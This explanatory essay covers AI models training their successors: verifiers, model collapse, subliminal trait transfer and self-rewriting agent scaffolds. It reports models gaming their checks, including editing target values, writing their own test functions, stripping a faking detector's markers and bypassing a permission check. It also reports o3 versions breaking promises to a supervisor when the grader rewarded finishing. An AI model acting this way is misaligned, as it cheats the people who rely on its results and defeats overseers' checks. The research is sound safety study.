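One objection to distillation is that the teacher model must already have the skill being taught. The same objection seems to apply to all model-written text, because a model's output depends only on its weights, its prompt and some random numbers.

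A verifier adds information to a model's outputs by identifying which attempts are correct. Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. On 1,000 such problems, the model makes 20,000 attempts and produces about 2,000 correct solutions, covering about 880 problems. The verifier picks out these solutions, so the successor can train on them even though the earlier model usually fails.

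The calculation assumes a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine has the same average, but repeated attempts don't help it solve any more problems.

When a model rarely succeeds, it needs many more attempts to produce a correct solution, and a faulty verifier does much more harm. The last column below assumes that the verifier accepts every correct solution and 5 per cent of wrong ones.

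| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for an 88 per cent chance | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 88 per cent | 20 | 31 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent | About 210 | 83 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | About 2,100 | 98 per cent |

Developers most need a reliable verifier on the problems where the model is weakest. A verifier that checks only the final answer also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

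Using more computation per example is another answer to the objection. A model may get a question wrong when it answers immediately but answer correctly after reasoning at length. Its developer can train a successor to give the better answer directly, and the successor can then use extra computation on harder questions. Genewein and colleagues are referring to this process when they suggest that AI is plausibly already improving the next generation's data.

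In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher has the same weights as the student but also receives a hint, such as a reference solution. Chen and colleagues call this the most closed training loop in routine use. It can go wrong because a model that sees the answer writes more briefly, and a student that copies this style may reason less than it needs to.

Tools can supply information that a model's weights don't contain. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few other sources. One model writes a question about a passage, a search program finds a related passage, and a second model uses both to write reasoning and an answer. For arithmetic, a program changes the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculates the answers, so their accuracy doesn't depend on the model.

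A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions. The other two had received extra training in the answer format. Part of SYNTH's advantage probably came from a leading AI model, whose answers were used to train the two models that wrote SYNTH's questions and answers. The SYNTH-trained model lagged similar-sized open models on tests of broad web knowledge, which a limited set of articles cannot supply.

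### Tasks with and without a check

Training on data produced by earlier models works best in mathematics, programming and formal proof, where checking answers takes little effort. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement is most convincing where the checks are most reliable, and that tasks created by models work very well when a program can verify the answers.

Training a model on the best of an earlier model's samples is much less effective for creative writing, conversation and choosing research questions, because drawing more samples doesn't help if nobody can tell which is best. Facts pose the same problem, since twenty guesses at a treaty's date are useless without a source to check them against.

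Training can go wrong even with a good verifier. Models that set tasks tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn them reward, and the solver runs out of new things to learn. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of reinforcement learning for code in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes to almost zero, even though the reward was verifiable.

### Model collapse

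A more general worry dates from the early years of ChatGPT, when researchers asked what would happen once model-written text filled the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta:

1. They fine-tuned the model on a set of Wikipedia articles.
2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original.
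3. They fine-tuned the next model on the artificial dataset and repeated the process.

The first model reached a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better). In later generations, which received no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, the increase was minor.

When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions some obscure fact, and each generation learns from 10,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 37 per cent, and later generations cannot recover it once it is lost. Limits on what a network can represent and flaws in how it learns add further errors. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in simple mathematical models, this process eventually removes all variety.

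In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. The loss rose with each generation when they replaced the previous dataset with the latest model's output, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

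They also showed why, in a simple linear model. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the total is proportional to n. If data accumulate, each round's output is a shrinking share of the whole, and the total is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. The original stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so what protected the later models was a fixed body of data that stayed in the mix, whether or not people had written it. The protection was less complete for images, where the error still rose slowly.

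*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that some dramatic collapses come from a programming error. Language models choose tokens partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random draws. One widely used program gave every request in a batch the same draws, and a fixed seed repeated them in every generation, so the draws favoured the same phrases each time. After three generations, the share of unique four-word phrases in one model's output had fallen from 98 to 15 per cent. When the seed changed between generations, the share was still 95 per cent.

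With independent random draws, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, but three became incoherent, so the seed problem doesn't account for all degradation. It also doesn't explain the 2024 result, because Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing at random. But beam search favours common phrases, which probably sped up the loss of rare ones.

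By 2026 researchers broadly agreed that models degrade when trained repeatedly on only their own unfiltered output, and that enough outside data prevents this, but they do not know how much is enough. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) mentions a proof that keeping any fixed fraction of real data limits how far a model drifts, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed fractions do not stop collapse. Both can be true because limited drift can still be large enough to ruin a model. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from one round of training on rephrased text, but their mixtures with textbook-style text showed patterns that collapse theory predicts.

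### Subliminal learning

Filtering cannot remove what nobody can find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, and called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
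2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

In the original experiments the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the replies, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Anyone can read all of the lists and find nothing wrong, as with the clean source code in Thompson's compiler attack.

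Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights slightly, which affects the numbers it writes as well as what it writes about animals. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it also comes to prefer owls. A model with different starting weights would need a different change to imitate the same numbers.

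The effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student trained through the smallest possible low-rank adapter, an add-on that restricts how the weights can change.

Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it usually vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) differed between training and testing, and partly for this reason they concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA adapters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it without adapters in Pythia, a family of small models, and Feng and colleagues found that more data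 strengthens the transfer.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and measured how much the preference had risen in those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
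|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97 per cent | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47 per cent | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16 per cent | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 per cent | 0.8 |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but transfer is far weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Ordinary prose can carry a preference from one model family to another, but Feng and colleagues note that such text keeps faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often spot.

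A developer can reduce the risk of a student model picking up its teacher's traits by taking data from an unrelated model, as NVIDIA did when it used Qwen to rephrase web pages. Specialist teachers built from the student's own base model would meet the condition for strong transfer. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also pass through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. Reading that text would therefore not help detect the teacher's preferences.

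Traits can also pass beyond the first student model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chains of ten models, with each model learning from filtered numbers generated by the one before. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6 per cent of the time and the tenth generation 21.1 per cent. After the initial drop, each generation kept about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because more of their output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

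When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the teachers' preference on every question.

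## Earlier models as graders and reward models

A teacher model gives its student answers to copy, or a probability for each token, but a grader gives only a score. One common way of training a successor on scores, called GRPO, works like this:

1. The successor answers the same question several times.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average from each score. Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.
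4. It changes the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

If four answers score 9, 5, 5 and 5, the average is 6, so the first counts as +3 and the others as −1. If the grader gave every answer two extra points, the average would also rise by two and these values would stay the same. A grader's errors do harm when they favour some answers over others.

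### Turning choices into scores

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. A reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model, turns such choices into scores. It uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A is one point ahead of B, and 95 per cent if A is three points ahead.

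During training, the reward model scores both answers, and the code adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the answer people chose. In the example, the model gave B only a 27 per cent chance of being chosen, so if people chose B, training narrows or reverses the gap between the two scores. The finished model can score millions of answers that nobody will read. *CDRRM* (2026) calls these scores opaque because the model gives no reasons for them, and argues that this encourages cheating.

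### Written principles and rubrics

In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method that replaced some human choices between answers with a model's. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, following a written list of principles, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and those choices helped train a reward model. People still supplied the choices about helpfulness.

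Unlike a constitution, which applies to every answer, a rubric can list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, based on a reference answer, and to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a judge model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming likely causes and 2 for asking about medication, and subtract 2 for recommending a specific drug. An answer that advises emergency care, names likely causes and recommends a specific drug, but doesn't ask about medication, scores (5 + 3 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

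Rubric grading is easier to understand than a bare reward model because a person can read the rubric and dispute its criteria, although *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that ambiguous wording can affect training. Rubric grading can also be cheap. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined.

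A fixed rubric becomes useless once every answer meets every criterion, because the scores no longer differ. *EvoRubrics* therefore trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers the questions.

Graders also select training data. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a rubric-based grader improved coding agents by selecting their training examples, and that the grader did not need expert programming skill to do so.

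When a grader decides which version of a system is developed further, one grading mistake can affect everything built later. Gong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task and saves the trick as a reusable skill. A model trained on the agent's later work may learn the same trick. A grader that counts finished tasks and ignores permissions will keep selecting versions that bypass the check.

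### What developers report using

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI grades Kimi K2's answers with tests and known answers where it can, according to its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers using rubrics that cover the assistant's general values and known ways of cheating. Some requests also have criteria written by staff. Throughout the training run, Moonshot retrains the grader on problems with checkable answers, hoping this will also improve its judgment on matters of taste.

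*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes model graders for chat, coding, search and the creation of documents and other artifacts. These graders use several alternative rubrics to make cheating harder. Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2.5, also checked the newer model's answers to artificial visual puzzles.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that replacing a simple rule-based checker with model graders in science and mathematics improved results by 2.0 per cent on average over 450 training steps. Rules probably reject some correct answers written in an unexpected form. For tasks without a definite answer, a reasoning model compares each answer with a fixed reference and penalises excess length. According to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers during training on tasks that are hard to verify.

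### Can a weaker model grade a stronger one?

An earlier model may be able to grade answers that it could not have written, because checking an answer is usually considered easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. If a model could grade only answers that it could have written, grading would stop helping once the successor overtook its predecessor.

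Grading by an earlier model works when an answer is easy to test on its own, but many answers aren't. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Most graders accepted most correct solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

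To see the effect on training, suppose half of a successor's solutions are correct and the grader accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones. Then 75 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct at the higher detection rate and 53 per cent at the lower rate, barely above the 50 per cent that would result from accepting everything.

Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A better grader didn't always help. On hard mathematics problems, graders' accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The graders often checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. In 39 per cent of the cases where a grader wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own working.

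Graders can be much more accurate when they have a reference solution and a marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), these reduced o3's average error in marking proofs out of 7 from 1.76 points to 0.49, and DeepSeek-R1's from 3.65 to 0.75. The proofs came from weak models and were mostly worthless, which made them easier to mark. The bigger limitation is that somebody must already have solved the problem, so this doesn't help with problems that only the successor can solve.

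Another approach is to train a strong reward model on a weak model's choices and hope that it learns the idea behind them without copying the mistakes. AI agents have also researched this problem on their own. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) warns that improvements on familiar kinds of preference may not hold when what people prefer changes.

Stronger graders are generally better. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes training one small model with graders of different sizes, and the gains mostly rose with the grader's ability. Even a grader with random weights produced a model that beat the original in 55.8 per cent of comparisons, so a small gain after training is poor evidence that a grader has good judgment.

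### How a successor inherits a grader's errors

Suppose a grader gives one point too many to answers that end with a confident but empty summary. If one answer in 100 does this, the grader's average error is 0.01 points, and a test on ordinary answers would probably miss it. But training makes such answers more common because they score well, until most answers end that way. Training reinforces whatever the grader overrates, so a grader's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite research by Gao and others in which continued optimisation against a reward model first raised the true quality of the answers and then lowered it.

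Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, saw this happen with answer length. They trained the same small model on medical questions separately with each of five judges, all using the same rubrics. The share of answers reaching a 4,000-character limit rose from 4 per cent before training to 97 per cent after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. On a test that cut answers off at about that length, this trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. The cut-off probably explains much of the drop, but a doctor or patient wouldn't want such long answers either. For a model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty halved the average answer length and slightly raised the score.

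Ordinary tests have the same weakness. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a number puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to change the target in its own solution file so that the test passed. On a set of programming problems, it learned to write its own testing function, which the grader then ran.

GRPO rewards cheating most on hard problems, where few other answers pass, because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. In a group of 16, with scores divided by their standard deviation, a cheating answer gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes and 0.97 if it is one of eight.

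Many graders also favour answers like their own. Chen and colleagues cite an early study of language models as judges, which found about 80 per cent agreement with people but also biases towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and the judge's own answers. This last preference may sometimes be justified, since the judge's own answers may be better. It does harm when the grader and the successor make the same mistake, which is most likely when they share weights or training data. Chen and colleagues describe a form of self-grading based on the model's confidence, which gives the most reward to the mistakes the model is most confident about. Zhou and colleagues mention evidence that checking works particularly well when the checker comes from a different model family, which is a reason not to rely on a predecessor from the same family.

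A successor that has learned such a mistake may grade the next model. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers also retrain the grader on answers it selected, its blind spots may grow with each round.

### Correcting the grader

One remedy is to check some of the grader's decisions with a slower, more reliable verifier. Li and colleagues started with models that cheated in about a quarter of their answers, and could recheck about a third of the answers that passed. They first checked the groups of answers with the fewest passes, where cheating is rewarded most, and penalized each cheat they caught.

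The size of the penalty for cheating matters. In the programming problems, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If every pass in a group is a cheat and the cheats get 0.5, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Giving each cheat −2.5 puts it as far below the failures as it had been above them, so training pushes the model away from cheating. All three methods below used this penalty.

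| Which passing answers the verifier rechecked | Answers that cheated late in training |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36 to 52 per cent |
| Single answers at random | 46 to 56 per cent |

Targeted checking also used about half as many verifications as random checking. On the number puzzle, it came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every pass, while using 28 per cent as many checks. A developer could have people do the rechecking and use the same method to choose which answers they read first, but Li and colleagues tested only automatic verifiers that they assumed to be reliable. A human auditor who misses the same subtle errors as the grader would help much less.

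Using several graders helps only if the developer combines them well, as Liu and colleagues found on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Worst single judge | 0.296 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Average of two judges | 0.307 |
| Same two, ignoring the answers they disagreed on most | 0.347 |
| Best combination | 0.364 |

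Ignoring about 5 per cent of the answers made a mediocre pair of judges slightly better than any single judge. The best combination also gave more weight to confident judges. However, GPT-4o mini marked the HealthBench answers and was also one of the training judges, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that can be marked without a judge, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406.

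There is less evidence about retraining the grader. Moonshot does not separately report how much updating Kimi K2's grader helped. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that adding a component called MetaRM to its grader improved every benchmark by 0.5 to 3 per cent over 200 training steps.

### When the successor aims at the grade

Even a grader that makes few mistakes can teach a successor to care about the grade instead of the task. While the two agree, nobody can tell the difference from the model's behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed:

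1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and the company's leadership wants another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how far each copy's style followed the grader's supposed preference.

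Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested. The Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it was less reliable for a model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

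In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
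|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. It became honest when it believed that honesty earned marks, but not when it believed only that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. These were unfinished research versions, so the percentages don't describe the released o3.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. For one choice of coding style, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training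 episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

Adding more varied training tasks may not remove this habit, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

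## Improving scaffolds and tools around a fixed model

Grades improve a model only through training, but a change to its scaffold can make the same model more useful within minutes. Zhou and colleagues divide a scaffold into five parts:

- Tools are operations that the model can call, such as running a program or searching a folder.
- Context is the text that the model receives on each call, including its instructions, the task and the relevant history.
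- Memory holds information from earlier work that the agent can look up.
- Skills are saved procedures for particular kinds of task, sometimes with scripts attached.
- Code ties the other parts together. It can also divide a job among several agents, for instance by having one write a program and another review it.

An edit to a scaffold or tool takes effect the next time the agent runs. For example, if an agent can change a file only by rewriting all of it, then to correct one line of a 2,000-line program, the model must reproduce the other 1,999 lines without error. A new tool that replaces one passage with another removes that source of error without changing the model's weights.

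A scaffold is made of ordinary text and code, so the agent can read and rewrite it. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tests each rewrite instead:

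1. An archive starts with one deliberately simple coding agent. It consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent receives the proposal as a programming job and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
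5. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt a further 140 on the harder benchmark.
6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four working children. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05. The system therefore favours good agents but still selects those it has rarely built on. This helped, since two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents.

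Over 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python software, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents could view and edit parts of files. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose among those attempts.

The SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, producing one new agent every four hours. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada identify testing as the main bottleneck in such loops. They use a language model to compare proposed edits in pairs, then run the full tests only on the most promising.

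Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM with parts of it removed. These scores, in per cent, come from subsets of the benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the original agent made every edit, the system still achieved about 60 per cent of the full system's gain. The remaining gain is evidence that improved agents are better editors. Luck is unlikely to explain it on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a SWE-bench run of the full system cost more than twice as much as one in which the original agent made every edit.

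### Agents that also rewrite the improvement procedure

The DGM relies on self-editing being a coding task, so that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Even among coding agents, the two abilities don't match perfectly. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent's potential by how well its descendants perform, because the agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide. Outside coding, the assumption mostly fails, since getting better at a task such as reviewing research papers does not make an agent better at programming. The agents also cannot change the DGM's procedure for diagnosing failures, which people wrote.

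*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change this procedure. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the job, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. People still set the rules for choosing parents and scoring results.

In runs on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, the meta agents built themselves a memory of past attempts and tools for tracking scores. In one memory note, a meta agent wrote that an earlier version had been accurate but rejected too many papers, and suggested combining it with a more balanced one.

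The researchers then tested how well the meta agents could improve task agents on an unfamiliar task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent. Each score is the fraction of solutions an agent graded correctly.

| What they carried over from earlier runs | Median improvement | 95 per cent interval |
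|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

An experienced meta agent was clearly better at improving an agent it had never worked on. The size of the difference is less impressive than it looks, because the starting task agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, so a meta agent that had learned to fix such problems could quickly raise the score a lot.

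The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves, runs that started with experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. *Hyperagents* states that these results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Better at the benchmark, or better at improving?

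In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) use the term "swap test" for a comparison of old and new improvers on the same starting system. Among studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 26 claimed a better improver, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. The October 2026 audit faulted *Hyperagents* for changing the task agent and the meta agent together. The November version of *Hyperagents* reports them separately, as in the table above.

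Three of the four swap tests favoured the later improver. In one, MetaRSI, a system that works on data and training pipelines, added 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with the original. The fourth test, of an early system called STOP that repeatedly rewrites its own improvement program, had mixed results.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which one agent rewrites the scaffold of another and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a set of AI research tasks. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then used an improved agent as the editor, in place of the human-designed agent that had produced it. Three runs with the improved agent as editor ended at an average score of 0.780, and three with the human-designed one at 0.782. The runs with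 the improved agent got near their final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion.

A better scaffold can be a better improver, though the evidence comes from a handful of experiments. Showing acceleration would require repeated swap tests in which each new improver beats the previous one by a larger margin than before.

### Scores that rise for other reasons

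A scaffold search can appear to make progress when it makes none. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop accepting every new best score will accept an average of 4.2 out of 99 proposals when none of them helps and each test score contains independent random error. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, and four and two in two other runs, so the number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress. Its results on four benchmarks not used in the search are much stronger evidence.

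| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The DGM's improvements also carried over to new tasks, though unevenly. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

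An agent can also cheat on the test. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to try to stop its model from pretending to use tools, a fault that appeared when the context grew long. The scaffold added special markers whenever the model really used a tool, and a detector counted the model as faking if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that added the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the code was not hidden.

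Optimising for a score does not always make agents cheat more. On a separate set of kernel-writing tasks, some of AIDE²'s kernels looked fast in isolation but crashed or lost most of their speed-up in real training. The share of its kernels that failed in this way fell from 55 to 32 per cent. Nobody knows which of AIDE²'s rewrites caused the fall. The final scaffold is hard to interpret, and one of its rules, meant for choosing among solutions, never changed a choice.

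*RRSI* (2026) restricts both the proposals and the selection to reduce overfitting to the search's test tasks. The resulting scaffolds did better on new tasks than those from an unrestricted search, and cost less to run. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) chooses changes by inspecting the code instead of using benchmark scores. Its agent reached 73.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but performance collapsed when the researchers removed the automatic checks that each new version still worked.

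Part of a scaffold's gain may come from using more compute on each task. The DGM's better agents generally cost more to run, partly because they make several attempts. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic scaffold search did not consistently beat simpler ways of using more compute per task with the same budget.

### What fixed weights allow

Suppose a model rarely completes a five-step repair in one go but completes each step 90 per cent of the time when it works on that step alone. A scaffold that gives the model one step at a time succeeds 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, of the time. If the scaffold also tests each step and allows a second, independent attempt, the success rate rises to 0.99^5, or 95 per cent. Rearranging the work will not help if the model can never do one of the steps and no tool can do it instead.

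*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) similarly argues that a frozen model eventually limits what a system can do, but that changes to the scaffold can enlarge the set of tasks the system can solve before it reaches that limit. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it.

The model also limits how well an agent can rewrite its scaffold. According to *Dalek*, STOP's average performance rose from one round to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, presumably because their edits made the improvement program worse.

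### When a new model arrives

A scaffold developed for one model may be much less useful with the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running other models in the DGM's original and final scaffolds.

| Benchmark and model | Original scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
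| Polyglot, o3-mini (used to test agents in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
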